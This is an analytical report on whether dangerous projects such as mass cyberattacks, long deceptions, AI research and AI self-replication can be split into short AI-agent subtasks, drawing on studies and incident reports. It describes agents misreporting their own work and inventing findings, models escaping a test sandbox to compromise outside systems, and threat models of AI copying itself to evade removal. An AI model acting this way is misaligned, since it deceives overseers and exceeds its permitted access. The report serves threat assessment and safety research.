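Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, counted this kind of disruption as a cost. They ran 134 two-hour episodes on a simulated network of 37 machines, in which a defender could shut down or isolate machines to stop an automated attacker. In many episodes, simulated employees were at work and set off false alarms. When the attacker headed for one particular machine, doing nothing had a lower total cost than using any of the automated defenders. When the attacker explored more widely and employees were at work, the best automated defender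 reduced the cost by about a fifth, while human defenders reduced it by about three quarters.

The human defenders did better mainly because they were good at ignoring false alarms. Only five people took part, and the automated defenders were either simple rules or small programs trained in simulation, not large language models. Still, the result suggests that effective defence needs judgment about which signs matter, and that judgment is also hard to put into a brief.

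Organisations are cautious about automating their defences. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, David Chismon of the NCSC warned that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do because they risk breaking systems that their organisations need, so he thought automated defence might struggle to keep up. If an organisation takes a day to approve a response, a 15-hour attack can finish before that response begins, and the attacker faces little active opposition.

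PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* cites reports from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC of attackers' agents that adapt when they meet resistance, sometimes within minutes. But the attacks can also leave conspicuous bursts of activity that defenders can look for.

### Avoiding the fight

An attacker can often avoid adapting by abandoning any target that resists and trying another. This replaces one long contest with many separate attempts, which is pooled work and splits well. If 1% of organisations have a weakness that an agent can exploit in one short run, about 100 of 10,000 runs against different organisations will succeed, even if no agent responds to a defender. An alarm at one organisation doesn't affect the other runs unless someone passes on the warning.

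Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned on 3 November 2026 that the country could soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. He said that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, though he didn't think AI had created new kinds of attack, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

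Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let attackers carry them out on a larger scale. The NCSC named ARTEX as the framework attracting the most attention. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, ARTEX came out in July, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

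The FBI followed with a warning on 5 December that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The main US civilian cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These warnings show that such attacks are happening, but not how many attempts failed or how often the agents met a defender who responded.

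Important organisations can have poorly defended systems. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among recent victims of AI-assisted attacks. A large organisation may have thousands of systems connected to the internet, and an attacker needs to find only one that nobody has maintained. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He expected openly available models to reach similar ability during 2027.

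Defenders can make this strategy harder by sharing what they learn. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other signs of ARTEX attacks, and called for automatic containment. Organisations can then use evidence from an attack on one of them to protect the others, so the attempts are no longer fully independent. *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that the NCSC also recommends placing tripwires where no legitimate user would go, which warn the defender early and use up an agent's time and attempts. Tripwires raise d in the formula for repeated attempts.

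Trying many weak targets works best when one target is as good as another. A thief can steal from whichever company has the weakest defences, but someone who needs control of a particular system has to deal with the people who protect it. An attacker could also strike many weak targets at once and do serious damage before warnings spread, which takes speed more than adaptation. Keeping control of those systems for weeks would take more adaptation, because by then governments and companies would be looking for the attacker and changing their defences.

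## Which work needs one line of judgment from start to finish?

Choosing what to research over several years and keeping up a long deception both need coherent judgment, because each decision has to fit with the others for reasons that may not be written down. In experiments, teams of AI agents do worse than single agents on some tasks. But most of the measured losses seem to come from poor handovers or pointless divisions of the work, so they are weaker evidence that the tasks themselves can't be split.

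### What the notes leave out

Suppose a research group drops an approach after a disappointing trial and writes in its notes only that the approach failed. The person who ran the trial also knows that an instrument was unreliable that week and that the result was borderline. If the group gets a better instrument six months later, that person might think of trying the approach again, but a newcomer who has read only the notes would have no reason to.

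The group could have written all this down, but it would have had to guess which details would matter later. A long project produces thousands of small observations, most of which never matter again. If the group records them all, the newcomer has to find the few that bear on the current decision.

People can also easily lose track of which evidence is weak. A researcher may consider one finding solid and another a hunch, yet state both with equal confidence in a summary. After several handovers, people may build on the hunch as if someone had confirmed it.

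Commitments to other people are hard to hand over because part of each agreement exists only in the other person's mind. For example, a manager may have let a colleague believe that her method would get a fair trial. A successor who breaks that promise may discover it existed only when the colleague reacts.

Choosing a research direction depends on all of this knowledge. Each choice may take only an afternoon, but people revisit it as results come in, and they need to know why they made it. If two directions are equally promising and each needs ten shifts of work in a row to produce anything, ten newcomers who each work one shift and choose at random have a 1 in 512 chance of all choosing the same direction. A note to stay with the first direction solves that problem, but if that direction stops looking promising, a newcomer has to understand the reasons for the note to know when to disregard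 it.

### Keeping a long deception consistent

A deceiver has to keep each statement consistent with what the listener heard before, what others heard, and facts that anyone could check. Once someone notices a contradiction, the deceiver can't take it back.

Suppose a long deception includes 100 occasions when a new statement touches on an old one. If a newcomer's notes omit the old statement 5% of the time, and a fifth of those omissions lead to a contradiction that someone notices, each occasion carries a 1% risk. The chance of getting through all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Better notes that omit the old statement only 0.5% of the time raise that chance to about 90%.

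A computer can store and search everything the deceivers have said, so that part is fairly easy to hand over. It is harder to write down which explanation someone accepted reluctantly, or what that person has probably worked out but not mentioned.

In the Second World War, the British double agent Juan Pujol García, codenamed Garbo, sent the Germans reports from 27 sub-agents who didn't exist. When one of these invented agents should have reported ships gathering at Liverpool, the British pretended he had fallen ill and died, and placed an obituary in a local newspaper. Many people worked on the deception, using detailed files on what each agent had reported. But J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that coordinated it, thought that, besides the files, each agent needed one officer who followed the case day by day. The British divided the work by agent and kept the judgment on each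 case with one officer.

AI agents could search a full record before every message, which few human conspirators could manage. The record would also be strong evidence against them if anyone found it.

### Five ways to organise the same agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured what happens when researchers divide a task among AI agents without giving them more computing. The study came out in December 2025, and the researchers later expanded it from 180 to 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five structures:

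- A single agent did the whole task.
- In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directed three agents and checked their work.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debated with one another.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator and also let the agents exchange some messages directly.

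The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Every structure had the same total budget, so each member of a team could do less reasoning than an agent working alone. The table gives each team's score relative to a single agent's on three of the benchmarks.

| Structure | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +57% | −70.0% | −14.9% |
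| Centralised | +80.8% | −50.3% | −3.1% |
| Decentralised | +74.5% | −41.5% | −5.4% |
| Hybrid | +73.1% | −39.1% | −2.1% |

The financial questions divided naturally. One agent could study news and regulation, another company filings, and a third operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources one at a time ran out of budget before it had looked at enough of them.

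In the planning benchmark, agents had to make objects in the game Minecraft by following steps in the right order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory check to another, though every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work. Kim and colleagues describe such subtasks as artificial. The losses of 39% to 70% therefore show how much a team can waste by dividing a job with only a few steps on a fixed budget. They are weak evidence about work that depends on months of accumulated judgment.

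Kim and colleagues used records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra effort went into failures of coordination. Their figures for this error amplification are 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Across the six benchmarks, independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. After the researchers accounted for other aspects of coordination, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict performance.

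Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that a team adds less as the single agent improves. When a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, extra agents tended to lower the score. This held for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, though the researchers tested them only on web browsing. Independent teams again did poorly with GPT-5.2, but they did slightly better than a single agent with the two Gemini models. The researchers didn't retest planning, where the losses were largest, so the evidence for those losses comes only from models that are now more than a year old.

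The best team size depends on the job and the budget. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, and that coordination overhead dominated in much larger teams.

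### Why a message can't add information

In April 2026, Tran and Kiela, in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team on the same budget. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in view, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. Since the agents write M using only C,

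I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises.

The two sides are equal when the message contains everything relevant to the answer. In the Towers of Hanoi, the positions of the disks are enough, which is why a million separate runs could finish the puzzle. When a task needs coherent judgment, no message of manageable length comes close to containing everything relevant.

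The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of what it has in view. Models often overlook things in a long or cluttered context, and a well-organised team can then do as well. The inequality also covers only information that is already in one place, so it doesn't apply when team members collect more than a single agent could read, as in the financial benchmark.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts, such as who directed a film and where that director was born. They gave four models the same number of reasoning tokens whether one agent worked alone or a team shared the budget. By their analysis, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which allowed almost no reasoning. But the differences were often small. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%,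 and chains of agents that each passed a message to the next averaged 37.6%. Handovers on questions this short lower scores slightly but rarely change whether the answer is right.

### People in ten-minute shifts

Researchers had tried dividing work among people in a similar way years earlier. Ought, a research nonprofit, studied what it called factored cognition, the idea that people can solve complex problems by splitting them into parts that can be worked on without knowledge of the whole. The interest came from AI safety, where some researchers hoped to build powerful systems out of many short, human-like pieces of work, because examples of what a person does in ten minutes are much easier to collect than examples of what a person does in ten years.

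*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on 40 mathematical puzzles, each of which would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes to solve alone. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and shared code, then passed both to someone who had never seen the problem. The players solved four of the 40 puzzles.

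The players spent 48 hours in total, enough for people working alone to solve at least 32 of the problems by the same estimate. That comparison is unfair to the relay, because players abandoned many problems early, and only 25 of the 40 problems had more than five players. But the longest relay went through 41 players, or almost seven hours of work, without success. Its code contained a one-line bug that nobody found in their ten minutes. That relay used more than four times the labour a single programmer would have needed, though far less than the 100 times that Greenblatt's test allows.

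One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and, in a few cases, spending the whole shift reading. This player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Debugging was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. Some players started labeling notes to ignore, and others spent their shifts tidying the document and listing next steps.

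More explanation doesn't always help the next worker. Goldhaber and Evans point to a separate study in which people took turns improving a tool. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers in that study suspected that the theory had led people to stop experimenting too early.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such problems. They couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the difficulty, and they thought players might improve with practice.

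In 2019 Ought moved on to dividing problems into trees, so that each person saw only one branch. In one experiment, participants judged short arguments about film reviews, each seeing only one step of an argument and not the review itself. They could expose some false claims because a step looked implausible. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected better results from larger trees, more kinds of evidence and different instructions.

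These experiments are of limited use for predicting what AI agents can do, since an agent can read a ten-page document in seconds. But agents also face the difficulty of deciding what to put in the document.

### Indivisible work or a poor handover?

When a divided task goes badly, the work may be impossible to divide, or the workers may have passed on too little information. One way to tell which is to improve the handover and change nothing else.

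ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) comes close to such a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. In one setup, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the other, the software also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed it when it grew long.

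| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The games were clearly within the model's ability, so most of the loss came from what the notes left out, even though ARC Prize found them unusually precise. They recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand that the model had invented. On games that the model solved both ways, it also used 49% fewer tokens when the software preserved its reasoning than when the model worked from notes.

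The other experiments mostly fit this explanation. The Minecraft teams lost because someone had divided a job that didn't need dividing, and the relay programmers did well when they were left a clear next step. None of these studies identifies a task that no relay could complete.

But the tasks lasted minutes or hours, and the games had fixed rules and a definite goal. The record of a year-long project would be far too long for a model to read at once, so the software would have to condense it many times. Each time, it could drop a detail that seems unimportant but turns out to matter months later. Good results on short games are only modest evidence that condensing would work over a year.

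AI agents still have an important advantage over people here, because a model often reasons in text that software can save, while a person may reject an option without ever putting the reason into words. More of the project's judgment is therefore recorded. These records don't help with what other people privately believe they were promised. Using them also requires every worker to see much of the project, which a secretive group would want to avoid.

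### A single agent can drift too

Leaving the whole job to one agent avoids handovers, but the agent may still contradict itself. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Specialists from American national laboratories had prepared the problems. The agents had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit, and could restart each problem up to five times.

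None of the 135 papers the agents produced met all the requirements, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity. In most of those, the agent described work it hadn't done. Agents also reported figures that contradicted their own logs, and in 21 cases they narrowed their assigned problem without saying so. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 papers free of violations. Six of the nine systems had at least one violation in every paper.

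The same agent kept the log and wrote the paper, so a handover between workers can't explain the contradictions. They may come more from a tendency to overstate results than from a failure to remember them. Either fault would be serious in a project that builds on its own earlier findings.

Models that spent more time didn't produce better work. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours on each problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra's median time was 1.3 hours. But comparing different models doesn't show that any one model gets worse the longer it works. GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its judgments of quality only about two thirds of the time.

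A separate run could easily catch some of this drift by comparing every figure in a paper with the log, which takes little time and no knowledge of the project's history. It would be harder for that run to judge whether a narrower version of the problem was a sensible compromise.

### How good is the judgment itself?

Consistent decisions can still be bad, so researchers have tried to measure judgment separately, using questions short enough for a model to process everything relevant at once.

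*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. An earlier Claude model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

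With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models on general agentic benchmarks but scored near chance here, so strength at other work doesn't seem to carry over.

The labels are also uncertain. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the benchmark covers the minority of choices on which experts can reach some agreement. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The gap might change if the researchers had more time and the model had more tokens and web access.

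Models do much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, carried them out. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In these tasks, one model kept the line of judgment and delegated the coding through written instructions, which separated the judgment quite cleanly from the labour.

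But Sherburn had chosen the problems, which seems to be harder for models. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse, but their benchmark is weaker evidence about the quality of models' judgment than a test that runs the experiments. They had models propose research using only literature available in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The benchmark rewards predicting what people went on to do, so a good approach that nobody tried would count against a model.

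TASTE and *TasteVal* are compatible if models are good at adjusting to evidence but poor at choosing before there is any. A project can rely on models' ability to adjust when experiments are quick and its goal is already settled. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people can delegate research tasks whose success they can easily measure with a number, but still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Most of those decisions are already made for a group copying a known technology, but a group attempting something new would have to make them itself and might wait months to learn that an early one was wrong.

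## Can a human or a program in charge supply what the subtasks lack?

AI can do most of a project even if the project can't be split completely. The orchestrator can keep the part that is hard to split, such as the bench work or the choice of direction, and hand out the rest. This weakens many claims that short AI runs could not complete a dangerous project, but only if the orchestrator can do the part they keep.

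### Who can do the part that stays behind?

Suppose an orchestrator has a chance k of completing the part they keep, and the rest has a chance r of getting done. If the two are independent, the project succeeds with probability k × r. Take an expert with a k of 60%, where the rest would get done 30% of the time without AI and 90% of the time with it. The expert's overall chance rises from 18% to 54%. With the same help, a novice with a k of 2% goes from 0.6% to 1.8%. AI has tripled both chances, but the novice still almost always fails. For the novice to reach the expert's original 18%, AI would also have to raise k from 2% to 20%.

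In laboratory work, an experienced scientist can do the bench work and recognise a failing culture, while AI runs do the reading, planning and data analysis. The scientist's time then limits how fast the project can go. If bench work makes up 40% of the project, the project would be only 2.5 times faster even if AI finished the rest instantly. Novices start without the scientist's skill, and in the Active Site trial AI did not clearly help them complete the core tasks. A program can't do the bench work unless it can use robots or hired staff.

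A skilled operator can watch how a live defender responds and write new instructions for the next run, but a novice may not understand what the defender did. A program can adapt only if its model can distinguish deliberate opposition from an ordinary fault, which the agents in *CyberPersistBench* often failed to do.

When a project needs coherent judgment, a person who has followed it from the beginning can make the decisions that depend on each other and delegate the work between them. An AI orchestrator can read more of the project's record than its workers do, which helps if the workers lacked information. But if it runs on the same model as the workers, it is likely to misjudge the same things.

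### Thirty targets and a few human decisions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example of this arrangement. In mid-September 2025 the company detected spies using Claude Code, and it attributes the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The group's software divided each attack into separate technical tasks and gave them to different runs of Claude.

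Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen login details, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. At that ratio, one reviewer could keep about 25 such runs going at once.

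The reviews mattered because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. An operator can catch a false password by trying it, but needs some knowledge of the target to recognise that a supposed secret is already public. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

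Human working hours also seem to have set the pace. The group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off, according to usage logs described in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Those hours cover about a quarter of the week, although the agents could have run nonstop.

### How much did the people contribute?

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the framework that ran the agents, and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That fits the reported share of work, since people who do only 10% to 20% of each job can do five to ten times as many. But the share covers tactical work and apparently leaves out building the framework.

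Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report gave outsiders little they could check and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing defences could detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical evidence privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the main US civilian cybersecurity agency, thought the disclosure useful but pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were.

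Answers to Easterly's questions would settle how much the orchestrator contributed. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere. The case is good evidence that skilled people can greatly multiply their labour, but the 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's rough estimate, which outsiders could not check.

A framework also takes a lot of labour to build before it saves any. Suppose attacking one target takes 100 hours by hand, or 15 hours with a framework that took 1,000 hours to build. The group saves time only if it attacks at least twelve targets, so for a single target it would be faster to work by hand.

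Such scaffolding has since become easier to build. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that free frameworks now reproduce much of it, and that the method used in 2025 has spread from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

### Cases with less skill in charge

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a case in which the orchestrator couldn't supply what the subtasks lacked. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, investigated a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, they used AI to break into more than 600 poorly protected network security devices in over 55 countries. The AI wrote technically accurate plans, but the attackers struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan. They couldn't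 work out why an attempt had failed, and they moved on from well-defended organisations to easier ones.

In another case, a novice attacker's poor judgment exposed him. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 recovered sessions in which he mostly gave vague instructions and let the AI work out the details. At one point he asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which included his full name and employment profile. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

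By the autumn, a person could contribute much less. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story, describes a hacker who set out their preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. From 25 September 2026, their agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, and the whole campaign used roughly $5,000 worth of computing. The evidence is more reliable than for the 2025 case because Reuters reviewed the activity and identified the victims, some of whom confirmed the attacks.

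The agents also adapted without supervision. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems and got into one after hours of trial and error. The attackers in the AWS case couldn't change plans like this. Better models may explain the difference, but so may a better framework or easier targets.

The hacker's task still needed little judgment, because any of the 1,200 sites would do and failing at eleven out of every twelve didn't matter. Some of the successes were minor. The appliance maker SharkNinja said its affected site held only product support information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took from the other sites.

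AI can also supply specialist knowledge that the person in charge lacks. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, analyses an attack on a Mexican water utility in early 2026 by someone who showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems. Without any such background, Claude recognised that one server on the office network was a gateway towards the utility's control systems and suggested it as a target. The attempt to get through failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

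Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of logs from many attackers, concludes that a person's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Skill in only part of the job can still help. One operator knew a great deal about bulk email but little about programming, and left the software almost entirely to AI. Their knowledge of email was enough to spot some of the AI's false reports, such as a claim that all 2,050 messages had arrived, but not to get the software working properly. A fault in how the system authenticated its messages lasted throughout the recorded period.

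### When can a program do the adapting?

A program can adapt to an opponent most readily when it can easily test whether the opponent has noticed. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation whose agents monitored whether known security products detected its tools, and rebuilt the tools when they did. The person involved stepped in mainly to refine the workflows.

This made part of a contest with a live adversary resemble the compiler project's loop of tests and repairs. It works because software can repeatedly get a clear result from a security product. An investigator who quietly watches a network, or a defender who sends the agents to a decoy, provides no such result.

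### Notes, task lists and tests

An orchestrator delegating work over days or weeks needs a way to preserve the project's state between runs. The compiler project used notes, a shared record of claimed tasks and a set of tests.

The spies in the 2025 case relied on such notes. Claude kept structured files on what it had found and how far each attack had progressed, so operators could take over from one another and a campaign could resume after an interruption. On the platform behind the October 2026 attacks, users set a start and an end point, and the agents also recorded their progress, according to UA.News' *AI agents helped hack over 100 websites, Norforge says*.

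Notes can preserve mistakes as well as facts. Suppose 5% of the findings in a file are false and the next decision depends on ten of the findings. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a reviewer first removes nine tenths of the false findings, the chance rises to about 95%. Claude often overstated its results, so this is another reason the spies' reviews were worth the delay.

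A task list, like a set of tests, covers only what somebody thought to include, and a worker who takes jobs from it won't discover that the most important job is missing.

The reasons for past changes are also easy to lose. The bulk email operator at one point asked the AI to reconstruct who had changed what and when. A substantial share of the recorded sessions was spent on problems caused by the AI's own earlier changes.

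A person can supply some of what the subtasks lack in very little time. In Redwood Research's post on large software tasks, Greenblatt expected that it would help a lot if someone spent 15 minutes giving the AIs tips every day or so. At that rate, one person could advise 32 projects in an eight-hour day. He added that the AIs weren't very good at using the advice.

Shared records also make a secret project easier to discover. In the AWS and Help Net Security cases, investigators learned about the attackers from plans, logs and other files the attackers had left on servers that other people could access. Investigators could reconstruct the work from the same information that an AI would need to resume it.

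### The cost of keeping everyone informed

If each of n workers must consult every other, the team has

n(n − 1)/2

links. Ten workers have 45 links, and 100 workers have 4,950. Suppose each link takes a five-minute conversation a day. In the team of ten, each worker spends 45 minutes talking. In the team of 100, each has 99 conversations, which take eight and a quarter hours and leave no time for work.

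A central coordinator reduces the number of links to n. Each of the 100 workers now loses only five minutes a day, and the coordinator spends eight hours and twenty minutes hearing from them all. An AI coordinator could read 100 reports much faster. But any of the 4,950 pairs of workers might still have made incompatible choices. Now only the coordinator can spot such a conflict, and has to understand all the reports well enough to do so.

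Adding a layer of management saves time but makes conflicts harder to see. Ten deputies in charge of ten workers each create 110 links, and nobody has more than 11. The deputies can look for conflicts within their own groups, which contain 450 of the 4,950 pairs of workers. The other 4,500 pairs cross between groups, and the coordinator can spot a conflict there only if both deputies include the relevant choices in their summaries.

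Few of these links matter when the parts barely interact, which helps explain why central coordination worked well on Kim and colleagues' financial questions. The espionage campaign had the same advantage, because its framework kept a separate record for each target and what Claude found at one company seldom had to agree with what it found at another. A coordinator would have far more to reconcile if the subtasks were thirty parts of a single new weapon.

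### With nobody in charge

When an attack is reported as having no human involvement, this often means only that nobody took part in the technical work. The security company Sysdig described an operation it named JadePuffer as the first known ransomware attack carried out by an AI agent. The agent recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds, encrypted more than 1,300 records and wrote the ransom note. But a person had chosen the target, set up the servers and supplied passwords stolen earlier, according to Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world's first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*.

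Google has since reported the first framework it has observed finding and exploiting software flaws without human intervention. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that activity on the server still suggested an operator interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

An incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed comes closer to an AI acting alone. According to Cisco Talos, models in an authorised evaluation with relaxed safeguards escaped their isolated test environment, found and combined real vulnerabilities, and compromised working systems outside it to reach their objective. People had set up the evaluation, but no attacker was directing the models. The models adapted their approach themselves, at least for a goal they could pursue entirely by computer.

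A project may therefore be splittable for an expert with AI help but not for a novice with the same help or for an AI acting alone. The AI has to supply whatever skill a novice lacks, so on computer work a novice can achieve little that the AI couldn't achieve alone with the same access and a clear goal. Tests of AI acting alone are a reasonable guide to what novices with AI help can do on a computer. They are a poorer guide to laboratory work, because a novice can also do physical tasks and get better at them with practice.

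## Which threat scenarios fall on each side?

Mass cyberattacks and mass persuasion split almost completely into short subtasks. Making weapons, disrupting defended systems and seizing a state each include at least one step that doesn't split. One failed bottleneck step is enough to stop a project, so the table classifies eight scenarios by their bottleneck step rather than by the share of the work that AI can take over.

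| Scenario | Parts that split | Bottleneck step | Source of resistance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass opportunistic cyberattack | Nearly all of it | Doing severe damage before warnings spread | Weak: defenders share what they learn | Strong for break-ins, weak for catastrophic harm |
| Sustained disruption of defended infrastructure | Reconnaissance, finding flaws, writing tools | Keeping services down while operators repair them | Live adversary | Moderate, mostly from simulations |
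| Pandemic pathogen | Reading, planning, data analysis | Laboratory production and testing | Tacit knowledge | Moderate for novices, weak for experts |
| Chemical and nuclear weapons | Calculation, parts of the design | Nuclear material; chemical production and release | Scarce materials, tacit knowledge, inspection | Good history, little evidence on AI |
| Mass persuasion and fraud | Nearly all of it | Reaching people; collecting the money | Weak: rival campaigns, banks | Strong for short-term opinion, weak for political outcomes |
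| Automated AI research | Coding, running experiments | Choosing what to work on | Coherent judgment | Moderate, and changing quickly |
| AI copying itself and surviving | Obtaining computers, installing copies | Staying in operation while people remove copies | Live adversary, coherent judgment | Moderate for copying, weak for surviving |
| Seizure of state power | Planning, propaganda, surveillance | Getting soldiers and officials to obey | Human cooperation, live adversary | Weak: argument and history only |

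### Attacks on computers and infrastructure

A mass attack on whichever systems are weakest is the clearest example of a scenario that splits into short, independent subtasks. The hacker whose agents broke into over 100 websites in the autumn of 2026 succeeded despite failing at more than a thousand others. Attackers can also soon get similar capabilities from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It is less clear that such attacks could be catastrophic, because thousands of thefts would not cause mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. To cause those, an attacker would probably have to hit many essential services at once, and nobody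 has shown that agents can do this.

Keeping a power grid or water system out of service for weeks is harder, because its operators keep repairing it. Suppose an attacker wants to keep 100 sites down, and operators take two days on average to restore one. The attacker has to bring down 50 sites every day, including some whose operators have just learned how the last attack worked. If repairs took 100 days, one site a day would be enough, so spare parts and practised repair crews are as much a part of the defence as computer security.

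Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defenders to keep up with attackers, but David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts it. Experiments so far don't show how the newest models would fare against defenders who respond. For now, sustained disruption probably resists splitting, but a single severe attack on a poorly defended service may not.

### Weapons that can kill on a large scale

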